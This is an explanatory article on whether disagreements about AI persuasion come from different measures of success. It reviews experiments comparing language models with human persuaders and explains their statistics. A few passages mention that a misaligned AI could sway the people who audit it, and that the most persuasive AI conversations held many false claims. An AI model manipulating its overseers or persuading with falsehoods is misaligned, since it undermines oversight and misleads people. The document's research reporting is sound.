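# Whether disputes over AI persuasion ability reflect different measures of persuasive success

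## When is a disagreement about AI persuasion only about words?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. In current research, the AI is nearly always a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, and it works through text, such as a single message, a forum post or one side of a typed conversation. Political campaigns, charities and covert influence operations are interested in these systems, as are people who worry that an AI could talk its overseers into a bad decision. Researchers have run experiments on AI persuasion for several years, but they still seem to disagree about whether AI is good at it.

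Much of the public argument goes back to 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that "some very strange outcomes" might follow. Lee (2023) reported the remark for Fox News a week later in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI models changed people's stated views on policy more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

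Others drew more cautious conclusions from the same experiments. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds but calls this the "easy" part and considers getting people's attention in the first place the hard part. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of superhuman persuasion in elections and foreign influence campaigns and found none.

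"AI is superhuman at persuasion" and "AI is not very persuasive" contradict each other only if the speakers mean the same thing by persuasion. Altman's forecast does little to clarify this, since he didn't say which humans AI would surpass or name anything one could count to check. People can also agree about the forecast for unrelated reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), published months before the comparison with debaters, treats the forecast as already fulfilled, but it is about the danger of "understanding" as a business model.

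### Taking the word away

Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the facts and differ only over the words used to describe them. William James gave the standard example. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Two people can agree on where the man and the squirrel went but disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means being north of the animal, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

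David Chalmers gave a more careful definition in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. A dispute can therefore be partly verbal, if people use a word differently and also disagree about the world. By this definition, the same sentence can also be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, depending on what else each pair agrees about.

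*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes two conventions for the word "persuasion". Some authors use it for both reasoned argument and manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, while others use it only for reasoned argument. The paper adopts the wider use, partly because it is useful to have a term that covers both but excludes coercion and exploitation, which "influence" includes. Simon prefers the narrow use. If a chatbot wins a voter over with an invented statistic, it has persuaded her in the wide sense but only manipulated her in the narrow one. Both sides can agree about what the chatbot wrote, that it was false, that the voter changed her mind because of it, and that this was bad, and disagree only about whether to call it persuasion.

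Most cases are harder to judge than this one, because people often cannot say exactly what they mean by a word. Chalmers's method of elimination does not require them to. The two parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would settle at least part of the original one. If there is such a sentence, they can argue about it instead, and if there is none, the dispute was verbal. Chalmers makes an exception for concepts so basic that nobody can state the issue without the word, as might be true of "good" in a language with only one moral term. Persuasion is not such a concept, since English has plenty of other ways to talk about changing minds.

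In a variant, the "subscript gambit", the disputants replace the word with persuasion₁ and persuasion₂, define each one separately, and check whether they still disagree about either. Chalmers offers all this as a rule of thumb, not a mechanical procedure.

### "Superhuman" against "not very persuasive"

Hackenburg and colleagues' claim and Tadepalli's can both be restated without the words "persuasion", "persuasive" and "superhuman". Hackenburg and colleagues claim, roughly, that in a typed conversation of about 15 minutes with paid survey participants, current AI models raise agreement with a policy by more than champion debaters or professional canvassers do. Tadepalli claims that the campaigns and influence operations that have used AI so far have not visibly moved votes or public opinion.

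Those two sentences do not conflict. Tadepalli accepts the first, saying that "on paper" frontier AIs are superhuman at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues do not deny the second, and they warn that an AI may never reach its intended audience and that long text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

Both claims can easily be true. Suppose a chatbot moves everyone who talks to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale, but only one in fifty targeted voters talks to it. If the other forty-nine don't change their views, the average shift across all targeted voters is 0.2 points, far too small for an opinion poll to detect. If we call the effect per conversation persuasion₁ and the effect per person targeted persuasion₂, the chatbot is very good at persuasion₁ and nearly useless at persuasion₂. Insofar as the two sides were arguing about these different measures, they agree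 once each says which one it means.

Tadepalli's objection goes beyond reach, the share of the intended people who ever enter a conversation. He argues that people who volunteer for a study probably do not hold their opinions very strongly and trust the chatbot by default. If so, the same conversation would have less effect on someone who had not volunteered. Hackenburg and colleagues concede that people who would not opt in may respond differently. They also found that part of the effect remained months later, which they think is hard to square with participants just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The two sides can therefore disagree without using any of the disputed terms. They can ask whether ordinary voters' opinions would move about as far as the volunteers' did if a campaign could get those voters to sit through the conversation. This is a question of fact that an experiment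 on ordinary voters could settle, but a definition could not.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the relevant facts. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, accepts the comparison with experts but still places today's AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Part of the reason is factual, since Linch judges that effects in the world look small. Linch also counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and much else as persuasion. Someone could agree with Linch about the size of each effect and still think a different selection of them deserves attention.

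People prefer different measures of persuasion because they want them for different purposes, so the choice is not just a matter of taste in definitions. A campaign manager wants votes from a whole electorate and so needs the effect per targeted voter, with reach included. A charity wants money. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those of its makers, could sway the people who audit it. The bottleneck Simon describes, getting people's attention, hardly exists in that case because auditors read the AI's output as part of their job. The effect per conversation is therefore much more relevant to that danger, and a failed election campaign is weak evidence either way. Tadepalli uses persuasion to test whether AI progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to vaguer ones, so he is looking specifically for the gap between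 results in experiments and in the world.

Chalmers notes that sometimes the parties have nothing left to dispute except whether one sense of a word is "what matters for purpose X". He would then have them openly debate what people ought to care about. Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal in effect declares it over. That would be bad advice for a choice between measures, because people can choose badly. An auditor who looked only at election results would underestimate the risk, and an election regulator who looked only at paid conversations might overestimate it.

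The definition of a word can also have practical consequences. Chalmers gives the examples of "murder" in a courtroom and "torture" in politics, where much depends on what the term covers. Similarly, if a law restricted "highly persuasive" AI, the systems it covered would depend on which measure its drafters had picked, even if nobody disputed the experimental results.

### How a persuasion experiment works

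Naming a measure means choosing an operationalisation, a procedure that turns a concept into something countable. For persuasion, the usual procedure is a randomised experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues' design for studying opinions on British policy is a complete example.

The persuadees, whose opinions the study measures, first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged three such ratings. Software then randomly assigned each persuadee to talk with an AI instructed to argue for the policy, a human given the same task, or, in the active control group, an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. After the conversation, the persuadees rated the statement again.

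Random assignment matters because people change their answers for all sorts of reasons. They think the question over, or get bored, or guess at what the researcher wants. Chance spreads the people who would have changed anyway roughly evenly over the groups, so a difference between the groups at the end points to the conversations as its cause. The active control narrows this down further. Its members also spent time typing to an AI, so the mere experience of doing that cannot explain the difference. The persuasive effect is then:

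effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose the persuaded group and the control group both start at an average of 51, and finish at 58 and 53 respectively. The persuaded group rose by 7 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect is 5 points. When the outcome is an opinion that people report, as it is here, the effect is an attitude shift. Because the effect is an average, 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that one person in ten moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

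Luck also plays a part in who lands in which group, so any estimate will be off by some amount. A 95% confidence interval expresses how much. In the simplest case, with n people in each group and ratings that have a standard deviation of s (a measure of how widely they spread), the interval is:

effect ± 1.96 × √(s²/n + s²/n)

With a standard deviation of 25 points and 1,000 people per group, an estimated effect of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.2. With 100 people per group, the interval runs from −1.9 to 11.9. That includes zero, so the smaller experiment could not rule out that the conversation had no effect. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true average effect.

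People's ratings after the conversation depend mostly on their ratings before it, so a statistical model that adjusts for the earlier ratings leaves less variation unexplained. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the unexplained standard deviation falls from 25 to 15, and the interval for the larger experiment narrows to between 3.7 and 6.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted for the policy issue. Their model accounts for the fact that each persuader holds many conversations and a persuadee may take part in several. Conversations that share a participant resemble one another, and treating them as unrelated would usually make the intervals too narrow. Ordinary online workers acting as persuaders shifted ratings by 4.7 points relative to the control group, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.1.

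If people who dislike being argued with drop out before the second rating, the groups no longer match. In these experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of matched persuadees left without giving a final answer, and the rate differed between groups in two of the four studies. The researchers therefore recalculated their main comparisons under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI's lead over humans stayed above zero.

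A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, so a narrow one is no evidence that on-screen ratings are a good proxy for votes or that paid volunteers resemble an electorate. Some of what people call persuasion is also hard to test in an experiment. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman described to the economist Tyler Cowen a case in which the whole world talks to one model and the model, with no intention behind it, "subtly convinces you of something". Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. The two may have been discussing different things, since a professor persuades deliberately and one class at a time. An experiment could not easily decide between them, because it needs a comparison group that has not been exposed to the persuasion, and Altman's scenario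 has no such group.

Researchers and commentators have measured persuasive success in seven main ways:

- Reported opinion: how far people's ratings move, relative to a control group.
- Comparison with human persuaders: whether an AI has a larger effect than a stated human comparator at the same task.
- Debate wins: which side an audience or a judge favours after a debate.
- Forum rankings: how an AI's arguments rank against those of human users on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion.
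- Lasting change: retention, the share of an immediate effect that is still present at a later date.
- Action: behavioural outcomes, such as signing a petition or giving money.
- Elections and influence campaigns: whether votes or public opinion shift in the world, where reach counts as much as the effect of each conversation.

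## How far does an AI shift the opinions people report?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure reported opinion, using a control group and ratings taken before and after the persuasion. An online survey can collect these ratings from tens of thousands of people, which partly explains why the measure is common. Published shifts range from about 3 to more than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and between issues, but a good deal of it comes from how researchers set up the measurement and summarise the results.

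### One set of ratings, several headlines

Suppose five people who oppose a policy rate their agreement with it at 20, 30, 40, 45 and 48 out of 100. After talking to chatbot A, they rate it at 25, 35, 45, 55 and 58, while a similar control group's ratings do not change. The mean shift is 7 points, and the chatbot has "converted" 40% of the policy's opponents, because two of the five are now above the midpoint of 50.

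To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the mean shift by the standard deviation. If ratings across the whole survey have a standard deviation of 25, the effect is 0.28 standard deviations, which is small by a common convention. If they divided by the standard deviation of these five people alone, about 11.5, they would report 0.61.

Two other chatbots, B and C, show how far the headlines can come apart:

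| | Before | After A | After B | After C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 20 | 25 | 33 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 35 | 41 | 30 |
| Person 3 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
| Person 4 | 45 | 55 | 47 | 51 |
| Person 5 | 48 | 58 | 49 | 51 |
| Mean shift | | 7 | 7 | 1.8 |
| Share past 50 | | 40% | 0% | 40% |

B has the same mean shift as A but converts nobody, because it mostly moves the firmest opponents. C converts as many people as A with about a quarter of the mean shift by nudging two people who were already close to the middle.

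The choice of measure can also change how models rank in real data. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 paid participants in the United States. They measured agreement on a five-point scale and also counted how many people expressed any support for the position the AI argued for. When the chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shifted opinion more on the five-point scale, by 0.52 of a step compared with 0.46 for xAI's Grok 4. But Grok 4 increased the share of people who supported the AI's position more, by 12.7 percentage points compared with 11.7 for GPT-4.1. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the difference in ranking may be due to chance.

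The units in these studies are also easy to misread. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. It gives shifts on a 0–100 agreement scale in "percentage points", so its average effect of 9.4 percentage points is a shift of 9.4 points on that scale, not 9.4% of people changing sides. Chen and colleagues instead use "scale points" for a difference in the share of people supporting a policy. Their "0.203 scale points" means that this share was 20.3 percentage points higher than in the control group.

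### What the researchers compare the shift with

Hackenburg and colleagues used a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so their 9.4-point figure is the effect of an AI compared with no persuasion. Chen and colleagues showed most of their control group an unrelated video, which serves the same purpose.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to one of two AIs that argued for opposing candidates, mostly without a neutral group for comparison. Their main result is the gap in candidate preference between the two groups afterwards. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), and the gap was 2.9 points. Before the 2025 Canadian federal election, 1,530 people talked to an AI arguing for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre,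 and the gap was 10.0 points. In Poland's presidential election that year, 2,118 people talked to an AI arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, and the gap was 9.9 points.

A gap of this kind combines the effects of both AIs. If the two AIs in Canada were equally persuasive, each would have moved people about 5 points from where they would otherwise have been. The Canadian effect per AI would then be roughly half the British one, even though the reported figures are similar, at 10 points in Canada and 9.4 in Britain.

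Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris AI in the American experiment moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This is consistent with the 2.9 figure because it covers only one of the two AIs, and only the people who had the most room to move towards that AI's position.

The largest shifts came from a smaller experiment that Lin and colleagues ran in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, support ended up 22.7 points higher in the group whose AI argued for "yes" than in the group whose AI argued for "no". The researchers did use a control group for people with extreme views. Compared with that group, the "yes" AI raised support by 14.8 points among 99 strong opponents, and the "no" AI lowered it by 5.6 points among 209 strong supporters.

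### A single message or a conversation

Earlier studies usually tested single messages. In Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), 3,832 participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words supporting it, and rated it again. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, did about as well as the human writers, who were ordinary participants competing for a bonus. Most readers changed their rating by one step or not at all. One step on a seven-point scale equals about 17 points out of 100, so the scale could not register a small change in any one person.

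In Anthropic's unusual control condition, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their ratings. That makes careless or random answering a less likely explanation for the other results. It provides little evidence of how far ratings of a debatable claim would have drifted anyway, because someone who knows that water freezes at 0°C has no reason to change their rating.

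Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message from the same model instead of a conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than its messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points (52%) further. The messages alone therefore moved people by about 7 points. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while a message takes about a minute to read and had roughly two thirds of the effect. A campaign that struggles to hold people's attention might reasonably prefer the message.

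### What makes the shift larger

Larger models persuade better, but post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a mass of text, can matter more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computation to train a model adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably had the same size but different post-training differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

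The researchers also trained models specifically for persuasion. Their more successful method used a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each of a dozen or more possible replies would change the persuadee's mind, and sent the reply with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models. It raised the effect of a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

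Personalisation had little effect. Giving a model information such as the person's age, party and reasons for their view added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Instructing the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. That increase can accurately be reported as either 27% or 2.3 points.

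To estimate the effect of combining all these methods, the researchers picked out the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22 checkable claims each, compared with an average of about 6, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The falsehoods themselves may not have helped, because when the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

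Researchers still disagree about how much facts contribute to persuasion. Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy instruction and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Lin and colleagues instead forbade their AIs to use facts, which reduced the gap between candidates by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

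That instruction may have done more than remove facts, though, because it also told the AI not to use critical thinking. A referee called it "extremely lobotomizing" in the peer review file that the journal published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). Chen and colleagues likewise point out that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. All three teams measure attitude shift but disagree about what causes it, so agreeing on terms would not settle this dispute.

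### Compared with a campaign advertisement

In their first experiment, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues also tested a real campaign advertisement, a 43-second video in favour of making illegal immigrants eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points compared with the control group, while the four AI models raised it by an average of 20.3 points, or 50% more. On the five-point scale, the AI models' effect was 37% larger than the video's (0.57 of a step against 0.42).

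Their result for the minimum wage is weaker evidence. Because of a technical fault, people saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used a figure from their earlier experiment. They reweighted it to match the new participants, which lowered it from 9.7 percentage points to 5.9, and compared that with 13.6 for the AI. In November 2025 they tested newer models, but without an advertisement for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

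The AI also had much more time than the advertisement, since a conversation could last up to 500 seconds. One conversation therefore had a larger effect than one viewing, but the advertisement may well have had a larger effect per second.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, instead use political advertising as the benchmark. They cite an estimate that it changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, and conclude that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". Both had refereed the paper by Lin and colleagues, who wrote more cautiously in the peer review file that their own effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American presidential race.

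An advertisement can apparently shift votes in an election by less than one percentage point, or support for a single policy by more than thirteen. Chen and colleagues measured the larger effect straight after people had watched the video. An AI's effect on a policy question will look enormous next to the first figure and fairly modest next to the second. Comparing an AI with an advertisement is informative only when the same experiment measures both on the same outcome, as the immigration experiment did.

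### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

Participants who have just spent several minutes with a persuasive chatbot can easily guess why they are asked for a second rating. Some may raise their rating to be polite or to look open-minded, without having changed their view. Researchers call this a demand effect, and Anthropic lists it among the weaknesses of its study.

The experiments gave participants plenty of clues that the AI was trying to persuade them. In a sample conversation from Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduces itself as "an AI designed to discuss and persuade on important policy issues". Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the peer review file, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Participants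 may still have worked out the AI's aim once it started praising one candidate.

Participants may change their ratings to please the researchers, and a control group does not correct for this. Someone who has watched an unrelated video doesn't know which way the researchers want the rating to move, so only the persuaded group can adjust its answers to please them. If two AIs argue opposite sides, polite answers in both groups would widen the gap between the groups.

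The best evidence that participants weren't merely being polite comes from the experiments that barred the AI from using facts. The AI argued for the same candidate in the same setting, so participants who only wanted to oblige it should have done so with or without facts. Instead, the gap shrank from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. If politeness adds the same amount whatever the AI argues, it can explain at most the remaining gap, which is about two fifths of the original in Canada and about a fifth in Poland. The comparison of two versions of GPT-4o also suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation, since participants had the same task with both but moved further with one.

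The Massachusetts experiment also measured opinions on related topics. Among people without extreme views, the gap between the "yes" and "no" AI groups was 22.7 points on the ballot measure, 16.1 on legalising psychedelics in general and 8.9 on legalising drugs, with no clear gap on cannabis. A real change of mind would spread to related topics in roughly this way. People who only wanted to please would have had to adjust their answers to each topic with some care to produce the same pattern.

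Participants might still be polite in a subtler way, by crediting a strong argument's quality in their ratings without adopting its conclusion. Part of the shift remains a month later, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out. A more direct test would be to tell a random half of the participants which result the researchers hope for. If their ratings moved no further than everyone else's, demand effects would be a much less plausible explanation.

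### Do only weakly held opinions move?

Another objection is that AI shifts opinions mainly where people have hardly formed any. Study designs give this some support. Anthropic chose topics such as the ethics of space exploration because it expected few people to have settled views on them. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for ratings to move in either direction. In the election experiments, the gap was about eight times as large for a state ballot measure as for the choice between Harris and Trump.

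Lin and colleagues have good evidence against the claim that people did not care about the topics. Their AIs discussed the policy each participant had picked as most important (or, for some of the Americans, the most important personal quality in a candidate). National elections are not obscure topics either, and the gaps in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. Chen and colleagues found large effects on immigration and the minimum wage, even though these are old partisan arguments in the United States.

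In the peer review file, the authors suggest that familiarity matters more than importance, and that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it, and the three countries differ in many other ways. The objection still partly holds for individuals. The authors report that politically involved people moved less than others, although they still moved, and that people who trusted AI moved more.

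One referee worried that a small shift means little for people with strong views, since a Trump supporter who goes from 100 to 98 would still vote the same way. The authors replied with their results on stated vote choice, which show that some people changed how they said they would vote, not just how strongly they preferred a candidate. In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI than after talking to the pro-Trump one. In Canada, the equivalent gap for Carney was 8.4 points.

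### What a shift of ten points means for a person

A ten-point increase on a 0–100 scale can move someone from mild disagreement (40) to being undecided (50). A firm opponent who moves from 15 to 25 is still firmly opposed, and a supporter who moves from 70 to 80 already agreed with the AI's position.

On a five-point question scored from 0 to 100, each step between answers is worth 25 points. An average shift of ten points could therefore mean that two people in five move one step along and the other three give the same answer as before. For most issues, that is a noticeable change in a group but a fairly small one in a typical member.

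How many people change sides depends on how many started close to the middle. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the AI's effect was equivalent to about 14 points out of 100 on immigration and about 13 on the minimum wage. But the AI raised the share of people on its side by 20.3 percentage points on immigration and only 13.6 on the minimum wage.

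## Does AI persuade better than people do?

A control group can show that an AI changes opinions, but to call its persuasion "human-level" or "superhuman", researchers also need to compare it with people attempting the same task. The verdict can depend on which people they choose. In a 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and champion debaters by about 8. An AI that shifted opinions by 7.5 points would outperform the workers and canvassers but not the debaters. The medium and the rules matter too, since someone who is persuasive in person may type slowly.

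### Evidence that AI and people are about equal

The main evidence for parity is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combines the results of experiments that tested AI directly against people. Seven studies available by late May 2025 met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons in total. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, which is AI's lead over the humans in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

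The pooled difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25, AI leads by half a point, and the interval runs from about one point behind humans to about two points ahead.

The near-zero average came more from a mixture of wins and losses for AI than from a string of ties. An estimated 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, and the rest was chance.

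Some of those differences are unsurprising because the studies measured different things. Most asked about attitudes or policy support, but one counted how often people chose the answer a persuader had argued for. Another asked readers how effective a message seemed, and readers can rate a message as effective without changing their minds. The human persuaders also differed. One study used amateurs from a crowdsourcing site, and another used messages from a public health authority.

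Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI model, the format (a single message or a conversation) or the topic explained why results varied between studies. None did so significantly on its own. Together, the three accounted for 82% of the variation, but the researchers warn that this may be overfitting, since they estimated six numbers from only twelve comparisons. The combined analysis also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the newer GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

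Another problem with the explanation is that there are too few studies to separate the effect of the model from that of the format or the topic. All the comparisons with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 used single messages, and all those with Anthropic's Claude models used conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. Tadepalli says these three factors explain most of the variation, and that this is why newer studies of frontier models in live conversation put AI ahead. He may be right, but the meta-analysis is weak support for his claim.

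The average also depends on which studies go into it. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same question to a system of AI agents that does meta-analyses on its own. The system included eight studies, five of them from the original seven, and calculated a g of 0.14, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. One of the three added studies should not have been included, because it measured which messages people preferred rather than whether the messages persuaded them. The system's question was also looser, since it allowed comparison with any message not written by AI.

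Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance other researchers have used to judge reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous for this question because 0.20 is larger than either estimate, and one analysis found no clear difference between AI and people while the other found AI ahead.

Most of these studies compared AI with people who were not experts. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, however, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants to write messages of under 200 words. The consultants argued for and against vaccine mandates, the deportation of illegal immigrants and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length, and 4,955 Americans each read messages from one source and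 rated their agreement.

GPT-4's ordinary messages moved people 2 to 3 points further on average than the consultants' did. Nearly all of that lead came from right-leaning positions. GPT-4 led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged and by 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates. On left-leaning positions the two were about level. All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, which is some evidence that they didn't put less effort into them.

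The consultants may also have been more used to writing slogans or full-length speeches, and to spending weeks on them in a team, as Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues point out. The study used only three human messages for each position, so one poor message could have lowered the consultants' results considerably. The study is decent evidence that GPT-4 could match a paragraph a consultant wrote quickly, but it is weak evidence about what a consulting firm can do.

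### Paid persuaders and a quiz

One objection to such comparisons is that the humans have no reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software secretly assigned the persuader either the right or the wrong answer to argue for. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

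Success here means getting a quiz taker to pick an assigned answer, whether or not it is correct. Quiz takers picked the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when the assigned answer was correct and 10.3 points when it was incorrect.

Those percentages include people who would have chosen the assigned answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone provide a baseline, and they got 70.2% of answers right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when arguing for correct answers, and the human persuaders raised it by 7.8. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and the humans lowered it by 7.8. Claude's effect was therefore between one and a half times and twice the humans' effect, a much larger relative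 lead than 67.5% against 59.9%.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. A one-question quiz would have shown nearly twice the lead that the full quiz did. Liu and colleagues found that people trusted Claude less after they had stayed confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. Their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

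A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the humans overall (62.6% against 59.3% on the types of question they shared), but it did beat them at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from their earlier experiment, without randomly assigning people to one or the other.

The human persuaders had a financial motive but weren't experts. They typed an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. The quiz takers also had little reason to resist persuasion, since most people have no stake in the answer to a trivia question.

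### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with both problems in four experiments, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. Three experiments measured attitude shift on British policy issues, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and the older GPT-4o.

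The table shows how far AI led each group of people on the 0–100 agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | Recruited from Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
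| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations over their careers | 5.9 |

The experts could win bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. The researchers gave the AI the instruction that had worked best in the large British experiment, which was to rely heavily on facts. At first, the human persuaders had no such instruction and no feedback on how much they had changed anyone's views.

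AI's lead in the same conversations looks much larger when measured by the share of initial opponents who were converted. That share was 16.5 percentage points higher for AI than for the human persuaders, or roughly one extra convert for every six opponents. The leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points also cover people who already agreed with the policy and had little room to move. A commentator could accurately say that AI beat champion debaters by less than 5 points, or that it beat human persuaders by more than 16 percentage points.

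The researchers found no individual debater who beat the AI, a possibility that the group average alone could not rule out. They estimate that true skill varies little within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so even a debater three standard deviations above the average would be only about 2 points better than it, less than half of AI's lead. But each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, and the researchers had to use the 0.7 estimate from the groups as a whole for the debaters.

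### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned to use a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, review their own earlier conversations, see how far each one had shifted the persuadee, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After that, the AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 for debaters before coaching, so coaching seems to have closed about a third of the gap. The researchers calculated the 6.0 figure within the debaters' own study, and it is larger than the 4.6 in the main comparison.

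The researchers also slowed the AI down. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. In the constrained condition, software delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and the researchers told it to write about 51 words per message.

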